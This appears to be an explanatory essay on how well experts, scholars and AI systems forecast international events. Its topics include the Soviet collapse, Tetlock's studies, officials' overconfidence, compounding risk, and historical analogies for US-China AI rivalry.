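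Russia had expanded for centuries from a position on the geographic edge, but Collins argued that after the Second World War it was surrounded, with NATO to the west and China to the south. It had also lost its advantage in resources. His figures for the 1970s gave the Soviet bloc 478 million people, against 493 million in the NATO countries and 960 million in China. The bloc produced goods and services worth $1,027 billion, while NATO produced $3,815 billion. Collins concluded that the Soviet Union would break up along the borders of its republics, which already had the formal institutions of separate states. He expected the breakup to begin with a military defeat or a political crisis and then accelerate.

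Collins was right about the borders, and the collapse did accelerate after the political crisis of August 1991. He lectured on the forecast at Yale and elsewhere in 1980 but published it only in 1986. Brzechczyn reports a cool reception from Soviet specialists, from liberals who wanted disarmament, and from Russian dissidents who would not accept that the Soviet Union was weak. That reception supports Hopf's view of the profession. The forecast also counts against the idea that the failure was mainly due to bad data, since Collins got the direction right with rough figures from the 1970s.

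Collins got the date badly wrong. In the passage that Brzechczyn quotes, the fragmentation lasts through the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017) gives the time frame as thirty to fifty years, which would still mean 2010 at the earliest. Someone who followed Collins in 1980 would have been confident that the Soviet Union would still exist in 1992. In his chapter *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986), Collins also argued that changes of borders and imperial control almost always involve wars, but the Soviet Union lost its empire and then broke up with little fighting.

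Collins misjudged ordinary people as well. He thought Soviet surveillance and indoctrination worked, and that strong separatist movements would emerge only after the central government had broken down. But mass movements were already organizing in the Baltic republics in 1988, although Gorbachev had loosened the controls first. Tsirel thinks Collins identified an important cause of the collapse but not the main one. He thinks the main cause was the Soviet Union's failure to outperform capitalism economically, as Marxist theory had promised it would.

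### Theory, information or choice

The replies to Gaddis point to three kinds of failure. Sometimes the theory is wrong, and gives the wrong answer even when applied to accurate facts. Sometimes the forecaster has the facts wrong, and accurate ones would have corrected the forecast. And sometimes the outcome depends on the choices of a few people, so even a forecaster with a good theory and accurate facts could only have given odds.

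Incorrect information explains much of the failure to foresee Soviet retrenchment. A realist who knew the true state of Soviet finances in 1985 would have had much more reason to expect a retreat.

The peaceful loss of Eastern Europe looks more like a matter of choice. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, reports a consensus among Western and Russian scholars that Gorbachev's policies were the immediate cause of the Cold War's end. Even Wohlforth concedes that another leader might have acted differently and that realism doesn't rule out the use of force in 1989. China's leaders sent the army against protesters that June. But Moscow had already shown reluctance to use force when it chose not to invade Poland in 1980–81, so Gorbachev's restraint was not entirely new. *Statesmanship and Theoretical Generalization* (2010) argues that IR scholars of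 every school neglect this kind of political judgement because they want general theories.

German unification also depended on a few leaders, who negotiated it in less than a year while rival plans were under consideration. The Soviet break-up differs because IR theorists usually take the existence of states for granted, so most of their theories did not cover whether the Soviet Union would survive. Collins could address the question because his theory was about whether states survive.

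Overall, the evidence suggests that theorists missed the direction of Soviet policy because their inputs were wrong, and that they could not have known how or when the end would come because it depended on the choices of a few people. It is harder to prove that the theories themselves were wrong, partly because realism, according to the political scientist Kenneth Oye (quoted by Ray and Russett), is too loosely specified for the end of the Cold War, or any other sequence of events, to test it. These conclusions are provisional, since Deudney and Ikenberry (2011), in *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, found scholars no closer to agreement on many of the causes than they had been at the time.

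However one divides the blame, this is a single case, because the four events were too closely connected to count as separate tests. Scholars also picked the case because it surprised them. A forecaster who had said every January from 1950 that the Cold War would last another year would have been right almost forty times before she was wrong. Nobody wrote articles about those successes, and without counting them, no one can say how often IR theory fails.

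## How accurate experts and scholars have been

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so that he could count the successes as well as the failures. For his Expert Political Judgment project, he asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 forecasts. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and most questions were resolved within five years.

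### What Tetlock's experts could and could not beat

The experts had trouble forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic figures more accurately than a simple rule that projected past frequencies forward. Specialists also did little better in their own field than experts from other fields. Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who drew on many. This finding counts against forecasting from a single IR theory.

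The experts in the project were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which would give every answer the same chance. They were worse calibrated than the chimp, however, because they were too sure of themselves. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did, and they reject the popular view that the project proved experts no better than the chimp. They also deny that it showed forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, since it presented no data on that.

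The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, writes that experts on geopolitics "often perform at chance levels". Its own tournaments covered American social trends such as political polarization and life satisfaction, and included no questions about war or diplomacy. In the first tournament, 86 teams of social scientists forecast monthly values for a year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or a sample of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had published on the trend in question or used simpler models. The forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, which made the test hard for everyone.

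### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also a psychologist, next tried to find out what makes forecasts better. From 2011 their Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament among five teams of researchers, set up by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Their project won. One question, according to Mellers and Horowitz in Good Authority, a political science website, was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on 31 January 2012. The project's volunteer forecasters all had at least a bachelor's degree and knew more about politics than most people.

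The organizers randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and gave some an hour of training in probability, to measure the effect of each. Both improved accuracy, as did open-mindedness and frequently updating forecasts. Some people did no better than random guessing, while others did very well and kept doing so, which is hard to explain by luck. The project called the best of them "superforecasters". The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that Mellers and her colleagues found superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

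Participants as a whole were still overconfident. When they gave an event a 95% chance, it happened closer to 85% of the time. This error adds the square of the gap, (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01, to the Brier score. Someone who had said 85% each time would have scored about 0.128 on those questions instead of 0.138.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 of the project's forecasts, from 1,832 people on 380 questions, to test whether exact probabilities are worth giving. Rounding the forecasts to match the verbal categories that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" or "very likely", made them less accurate. As an example of how vague words can mislead, they cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President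 Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

### Quick judgements by security officials

The volunteers in the tournament were mostly outsiders, but Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. They were students at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, and together they made 63,130 judgements. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

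Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true less than 60% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They generally gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Saying 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time worsens the Brier score by (0.90 − 0.57)² ≈ 0.11, about eleven times the penalty on the Good Judgment volunteers' 95% forecasts.

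The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they were shown. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives. To test it, he asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. This might help explain why both sides in a war can expect to win.

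Friedman randomly assigned some officials to spend about two minutes, before the survey, reading about how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities. They still did worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question, which would have scored 0.25. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

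These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, and officials would take more care over a real decision. The smaller set of forecasts in the study showed even more overconfidence, although those questions may have been harder. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the bias, because people look more overconfident when a quiz favours surprising answers. Reversing the wording of a question does not remove this problem. However, Friedman found the same bias in virtually every subset of his questions.

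Studies of finished intelligence work are more encouraging. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the forecasts underconfident. Another analysis, of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, found them badly overconfident at first but better in later years. Review by colleagues may correct some of individuals' errors. Still, Friedman's results are a problem for the many realists who assume that high stakes lead officials to judge uncertainty rationally.

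### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Rivalries between great powers last for decades, and hardly anyone has scored forecasts over such periods. Tetlock put some long-range questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997, almost as an afterthought, and he and his colleagues could finally score the 25-year forecasts in 2022. They chose two slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. One was whether each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with at least one verifiable test explosion. The other, asked only in 1997, was whether particular borders would change or a region would secede. Forecasters gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute on each country.

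| | Nuclear spread | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from always giving the overall frequency of change | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Non-experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

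Experts on nuclear weapons clearly did better than the other participants, well-educated generalists. They gave higher probabilities to the countries that did go nuclear and raised fewer false alarms. One set of forecasts from 1997 came with the explanation that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. On borders, experts had no advantage, and accuracy declined over longer forecast periods about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons. Both groups still beat a rule that always predicted the overall frequency of change, even though nobody in 1997 could have known that frequency.

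Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), suggests that outsiders overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, while anyone who follows the news can understand a border dispute. Tetlock and colleagues add that the engineering behind a bomb follows well-understood principles, unlike the politics of secession. If they are right, AI experts may be good at forecasting which countries will be able to build advanced systems. Whether a rival would attack the leading country is a political question, and is probably more like the questions about borders.

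The samples were very small. Four of the thirteen forecasters in 1988 counted as nuclear experts, as did eleven of the thirty-four in 1997, and nine people counted as experts on borders. The five nuclear changes in the table are three events, because Pakistan and North Korea appear in both years' questions. The significance tests also treat the forecasts for one country at 5, 10 and 25 years as independent evidence, although they are closely related. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose easy questions in a calm period of history, and offer the study as a starting point for better ones.

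A larger test over a shorter period found no such advantage. In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that came due by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate.

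The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within twenty-five, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had done so in the first ten years, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better. A good record over decades without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster would have foreseen one.

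For unlikely disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If an attack occurs, a forecaster who said 2% scores 3.91 and one who said 6% scores 2.81. Their Brier scores would be 0.96 and 0.88, which are much closer in proportion. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so it penalizes forecasters far more for dismissing a disaster that then happens.

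### How a small risk adds up

Forecasters over long periods often make a mistake that has nothing to do with their knowledge of politics. They misjudge how a small yearly risk accumulates. If an event has the same independent chance f in each of T periods, the chance of avoiding it throughout is (1 − f)ᵀ, so the chance that it happens at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the risk over a hundred years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It would be wrong to add up the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or to average them, which gives 1%.

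Tetlock and colleagues checked their forecasters' estimates against the formula for compounding a constant risk. Under that formula, a person who gives an event a 20% chance in five years should give it 36% in ten (1 − 0.8²) and 67% in twenty-five (1 − 0.8⁵). The forecasters' answers differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by 10. Most people whose five-year estimates were 10% or more raised them too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

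The answer scale made things worse because it offered only steps of ten percentage points. Forecasters had to choose between 0 and 10% for unlikely events, and 65% of all their answers were zero. This rounding matters more over long periods. A five-year risk of 4% compounds to 18% over twenty-five years, but a forecaster who rounds it down to zero and then compounds it will get zero over any period.

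The formula also needs care when the yearly risk is unknown, because using the average overstates the long-run risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The risk over a century is then about 87% in the first case and zero in the second, which averages to about 43%. A known yearly risk of 1% would give 63%. A forecaster should also lower the estimate as years pass without a war, because a long peace makes the safer possibility more likely. This applies to AI rivalry, where people disagree about whether there is any serious risk of attack.

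### Scholars on Russia and Ukraine

The TRIP project, whose catalogue of IR articles Fomin and colleagues used, also polls scholars about current events. From 24 to 27 February 2014 it asked whether Russian forces would intervene in the crisis in Ukraine. Only 14% of 905 scholars said yes, but on 28 February Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol in Crimea. An analysis published on Good Authority found that specialists in security or in Russia and Eastern Europe did somewhat better than the rest, and that scholars at the 25 most prestigious institutions did worst.

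The analysis also compared schools of thought and found that scholars who belonged to none did best, with realists close behind. Liberals rarely expected an intervention and often answered with a definite no, while many constructivists chose "don't know". Among liberals and constructivists, 15% of those who studied international law and organizations answered correctly, compared with 7% of those who didn't. This is some evidence against the possible explanation that liberals trusted too much in international law, and it suggests that a theory misleads people most outside their own speciality.

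One poll can't show that realists forecast better, because people who expect military intervention in every crisis would have got this one right too. The poll also didn't record probabilities, so a scholar who put the chance of intervention at 40% and one who put it at zero would both reasonably have answered no, though the first would deserve a better score.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments warned publicly that Russia was about to attack. French military intelligence doubted it, and General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his analysts had thought Russia would lose too much by invading. Many of those who foresaw the invasion wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

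The realist John Mearsheimer has a mixed record on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. In 1993 he argued that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons to deter a Russian attack, which now looks far-sighted. In 2014 he wrote that trying to subdue Ukraine would be like "swallowing a porcupine", and that Vladimir Putin surely understood this. He may have been right about the difficulty, but Putin tried anyway. A forecaster could have used realism to predict either that Russia would try to subdue Ukraine or that it would not, depending on how they assumed Putin saw the costs.

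Poast defends a third forecast by Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to instability and war. In a footnote, Mearsheimer made this conditional on the end of NATO. NATO survived and expanded, and Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". That is too generous, because a forecast whose condition never comes true has neither failed nor succeeded and should be left out of the count.

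### Who does the grading

Scholars appear to have done better in other TRIP polls, though much depends on who grades them. Scanlon (2019), in *A Look Back at Past Predictions*, credits them with predicting in 2015 that Greece would keep the euro and that violence in the South China Sea was unlikely. He marks them down for believing that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Sixty-four percent expected Iran to comply fully with a provision of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Scanlon counts this as an error because Iran refused to let inspectors into military sites, but Donovan (2019), in *Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions*, cites it as a success because inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement. Scanlon and Donovan were students working for the same project, and they wrote within months of each other.

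Donovan also looked at how confident scholars were in their estimates of the chance of war between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea within ten years. Fifty-eight percent rated their confidence at 6 or more out of 10. Those who gave the most extreme answers were the most confident. Of eleven scholars who saw no chance of war, ten were more confident than not.

Few theorists have checked their own forecasts as openly as Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese realist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In his book *Inertia of History* (2013), he made predictions about the world in 2023, which he reviewed at a seminar in January 2024. In his account, published in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong*, he counts 298 predictions, of which 296 could be checked, and judges 243.5 of those (82.3%) correct. He gave half a point to the prediction that China and the United States would have the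 most internet users, because India had overtaken the United States.

Scholars presented assessments at the seminar, but it took place at Yan's own university, and he calls the figures "preliminary statistics" without saying who did the counting. The percentage is also hard to interpret because Yan gave no probabilities, which rules out a Brier score, and he doesn't compare his results with a simple forecast that existing trends would continue. If four in five of his predictions described what nearly everyone expected, 82% would be unremarkable. Yan himself says that predictions matching mainstream opinion add little even when they come true.

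Yan's account of his errors is more useful than the total. He says national pride led him to overestimate China's growth. He expected neighbours such as Japan and the Philippines to draw closer to China as it grew stronger, but they moved towards the United States. He was better at forecasting the balance of power among the major states than events that depended on particular leaders, such as the annexation of Crimea. Most of his errors concerned the second five years. He concludes that forecasters should rely on realism for the coming decade and avoid liberalism and constructivism, although his count doesn't compare the three theories.

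In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), Tetlock argues for comparing the forecasting records of rival schools. He thinks it unfair to reject a theory because its forecasts fail, but reasonable to ask how accurate a theorist who joins a policy debate has been. A realist's good record would be little evidence that realism is true, but it would help readers judge how much to trust that realist on, say, the effects of restricting chip exports. Tetlock and colleagues also want rival schools to commit to bets in advance.

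### Formal models against experts

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds game-theoretic models, has replied to Tetlock that forecasters can do much better than unaided experts. His method begins with interviews in which specialists list everyone with a stake in a decision and estimate each one's preferred outcome, influence and degree of concern, which he calls salience. A first approximation to the forecast is the average of the preferred outcomes, weighted by influence times salience.

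Suppose, with invented figures, that three ministries are deciding how strict a new export control should be, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Ministry | Preferred outcome | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 90 | 50 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Trade | 20 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| Foreign affairs | 50 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |

The weighted average is about 57. Weighting by influence alone would give 47.5, because it would ignore that the trade ministry, the strongest party, cares less than the others. The full model then simulates rounds of bargaining in which the parties pressure one another and change their positions.

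Tetlock objected that these models' record came mainly from work for governments and businesses, where outsiders couldn't check it. Bueno de Mesquita answered that peer-reviewed publications contain hundreds of forecasts made before the outcome, and that his models have beaten both experts and rival models with few false alarms or misses. Stanley Feder, who used such models at the CIA, reported that the models and conventional analysis were each right about 90% of the time, but the models hit the "bull's eye" twice as often because their forecasts were more specific.

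The comparison is a little misleading, because the inputs come from the experts. The evidence indicates that specialists are better at knowing the parties' positions than at predicting what those positions will lead to. The method also needs a defined issue and a known list of parties, so it suits forecasting a vote on export controls but not whether a state will still exist in ten years. Statistical models that estimate the risk of war from past conflicts are a separate approach.

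### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. In late 2025, the best model scored 0.101 on a test called ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with searches for recent news.

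Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes this claim in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that make them accurate. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the age of the forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

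Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy prediction markets, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the test in August and found that none, including the superforecasters' median forecast, reliably beat the market price. This casts doubt on the test as much as on the systems.

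Results are also close in live competitions, which avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting website with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of the website's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two sides were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would arise by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

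All of these contests mix geopolitics with subjects such as economic data and sport, so they don't show how well AI forecasts wars or alliances. Most of the questions also come due within months. IR theory supplies only conditional forecasts, and AI's skill at these is unproven, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the researchers thought the systems were still behind the best humans. Nobody has shown that AI can forecast decades ahead either.

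Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten lists among their failures. Forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust slightly, which may work badly for a technology changing so fast. Some experts think these underestimates are all one mistake, because progress in different areas of AI is correlated, and they expect forecasts to improve. Researchers say that telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress makes it raise its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow.

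## Reasoning from historical analogies

When a new technology has no usable base rate, people often pick a single past case that shares some features with the present and expect the same outcome. For example, someone might argue that the United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons and agreed to limits after some frightening crises, so the United States and China, which now compete over AI, will also agree to limits once something frightens them enough.

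The last step works only if the matched features caused the old outcome. The superpowers may have agreed because each could destroy the other and count its missiles by satellite. If so, rivalry and fear will not be enough to produce an agreement on AI. An analogy uses only one case, and we can't tell from one case which features mattered.

### Vietnam in 1965

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use historical analogies to work out what to do, as well as to justify policies they have already chosen. Sceptics accept only the second use. Khong identifies six "diagnostic tasks" that analogies help leaders perform: defining the situation, judging what is at stake, finding a possible response, and judging whether that response would succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

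Khong's main case is the American decision to fight in Vietnam. In July 1965 South Vietnam was losing to communist insurgents, and President Lyndon Johnson could withdraw, keep American involvement at its current level or send many more troops. His advisers appealed to three past events. In Korea, American-led forces had saved the south from a northern invasion in 1950, but China entered the war when those forces advanced towards its border. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war began a year later. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists overran a French garrison, and France gave up Indochina. The table shows roughly what people who cited each event concluded.

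| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The communist north is attacking the south | An aggressor is testing the other powers | A foreign army is fighting a nationalist revolution |
| Stakes | Containment and American credibility | Perhaps another world war | Lower than Washington believes |
| Response | Send troops but limit the war | Resist early | Negotiate a way out |
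| Chance of success | Good | Good, if resistance comes early | Poor |
| Morality | Right to defend a victim | Wrong to appease | Doubtful |
| Dangers | China may enter the war | Waiting makes it worse | A long war that ends in withdrawal anyway |

George Ball, the under secretary of state, used the French defeat in Vietnam to argue against escalation. He opened his memo to Johnson of 1 July 1965, *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*, by warning that no number of foreign troops could guarantee victory, according to ADST, an oral-history archive for American diplomats. He urged Johnson to accept the short-term drawbacks of a settlement before committing large forces.

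Khong argues that Korea was the analogy that most influenced Johnson's decision to intervene in Vietnam, and his best evidence is how Johnson fought the war. Munich and Korea both gave reasons to intervene, but only Korea also gave a reason to hold back. Johnson sent troops and gradually increased the bombing, but he did not invade North Vietnam. However, he also wanted to protect his domestic programme from the cost of a bigger war, which would have led him to a similar choice without any analogy.

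The same event could also support opposite conclusions. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, Ball too used Korea, to warn that Washington had misjudged how easily China could be drawn into that war. Students using NYSEAN's teaching case *Americanizing The Vietnam War* have to explain why officials drew so many contradictory "lessons of Korea".

Ball was right about the war's outcome, but the officials who thought about Korea may have been right to worry about China. It sent engineers and anti-aircraft crews to North Vietnam, though never a field army like the one it had sent to Korea.

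### Which cases come to mind

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why some events dominate people's thinking. An event influences people most if they experienced it first-hand, if they were starting their adult lives or careers at the time, if it greatly affected their country, and if they know few other cases to compare it with. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state and a firm believer in the Korean parallel, had been responsible for East Asia at the State Department when the Korean War broke out. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s.

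Jervis also found that people remember what happened but rarely ask why. When a firm policy precedes a success, they credit the policy, even if it would have failed in slightly different circumstances.

Superficial resemblances can be enough to bring a historical case to mind. In an experiment that the psychologist Thomas Gilovich published in 1981, students read about an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Some versions contained irrelevant reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others contained irrelevant reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War versions recommended stronger intervention.

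Each generation tends to have its own standard case. The historian Michael Howard, quoted in a Virginia Quarterly Review essay on the legacy of the Vietnam War, remarked that "Vietnam" had become for one generation what "Munich" or "Pearl Harbor" was for the previous one. By this reasoning, the atomic bomb is an odd standard case for AI, because hardly anyone now in office took part in the early Cold War. Its appeal more likely comes from its enormous consequences. According to the preface to his essay, Jeffrey Record, who studied how American leaders relied on Munich and Vietnam, examined the danger that future leaders would act on Cold War analogies while knowing little about the Cold War.

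### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a way to resist alluring analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In a passage reproduced in *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015), they ranked analogies as "irresistible", "captivating" or "seductive". Their example of an irresistible analogy was the comparison of North Korea's 1950 invasion of the South with the aggression of the 1930s. They advised officials to write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then to list its similarities to and differences from the past case before discussing what to do.

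*From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (Robinson, 2011) gives material for such a list of similarities and differences. In both wars a communist north fought a non-communist south in East Asia, both became limited wars, and both involved guerrillas as well as regular troops. One difference is that the United States had a United Nations mandate in Korea but faced international criticism over Vietnam. The similarities outnumber the differences here, but counting them would be misleading, because another difference mattered more than all the similarities to whether American methods would work. The Korean War began with an open invasion by a regular army, while much of the fighting in Vietnam was an insurgency inside the south. In July 1965 Johnson's national security adviser included in a list of doubts about the war that conventional troops would be doing an unconventional job (Bundy, 1965).

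McGeorge Bundy also tried something close to Neustadt and May's method two decades before their book, and it didn't help. In a memo to Johnson, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), he examined Ball's analogy point by point. He stressed that France had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule and concluded that the American position was not fundamentally similar. The difference in motives was real, but it had little bearing on whether a foreign army could defeat this insurgency, which was the subject of Ball's warning. Anyone who wants to dismiss an unwelcome analogy can always find differences. A useful list of differences therefore has to include whether each one would change the outcome, and in which direction.

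### Three comparisons for AI

Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, including a brain, an alien, a judge, a pollutant and a nuclear weapon. He groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or its unintended effects. He doesn't think any of them is simply wrong, but each draws policymakers' attention to different problems. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons will think about races between states and proliferation, while someone who compares it to electricity will think about its uses across the economy and who gains from them.

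The effect has limits, however. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read crime described as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than those who read it described as a "virus", but a majority of the "virus" group also preferred law and order.

The table applies Neustadt and May's remedy to three of the most common comparisons.

| Comparison | Forecast about rivalry | Likenesses | Differences |
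|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | States race to be first, the leader soon loses its monopoly, and the rivals settle into deterrence | Civilian and military uses; possible catastrophe; great strategic value | Private firms lead; software is easy to copy; governments don't agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima |
| Arms race | Each side matches the other's progress, neglects safety and comes closer to war | Each side fears falling behind and reacts to the other | Most uses are civilian; there is no single weapon to stockpile |
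| Electricity or the Industrial Revolution | Power shifts over decades towards states that use the technology most widely | Uses in every industry; firms must reorganize to benefit | Software can spread faster than power stations; AI might speed up its own development |

**The atomic bomb.** Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of the best known is by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction. They expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, and the prospect of sabotage to discourage such bids. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, argues that this threat is not credible, partly because neither side could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. This objection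 tests the analogy better than a general list of differences between chips and warheads would, because the forecast depends on the threat being credible.

The "nuclear analogy" is several analogies, because writers choose different moments in nuclear history. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. According to one study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In 1968 the two superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after each had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. A forecaster who compares today with 1946 will expect China to refuse an American plan for AI, while one who compares it with 1968 will expect the United States and China to cooperate in keeping advanced AI from everyone else.

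The early nuclear years are also relevant to whether the leading AI state will face a preventive attack by October 2036. While it was behind, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union spied on the Americans and built its own bomb instead of attacking them. Some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up, but President Truman did not order an attack. The most alarming of the three comparisons therefore gives little reason to expect a preventive attack by either side. However, it is only one case, and Moscow may have held back only because it expected to catch up.

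Politicians and journalists compare AI competition to an arms race more readily than scholars do. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the comparison for AI as a whole, because AI has many uses and isn't a specific weapon, but accept that an arms race in military AI is possible. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage warns that competition is already leading developers to cut corners. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent races. In this model, spending more on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The model also implies that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

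Even if the AI rivalry closely resembled an arms race, that would not justify a forecast of war. Britain had largely won its naval race with Germany by 1912, and the war that came two years later began with a crisis in the Balkans. The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union ended without a war between them. Hatz's review also covers the Space Race, in which the same two countries competed largely for prestige. If prestige drives much of the AI rivalry, governments may spend heavily to be first without thinking that coming second would threaten their survival.

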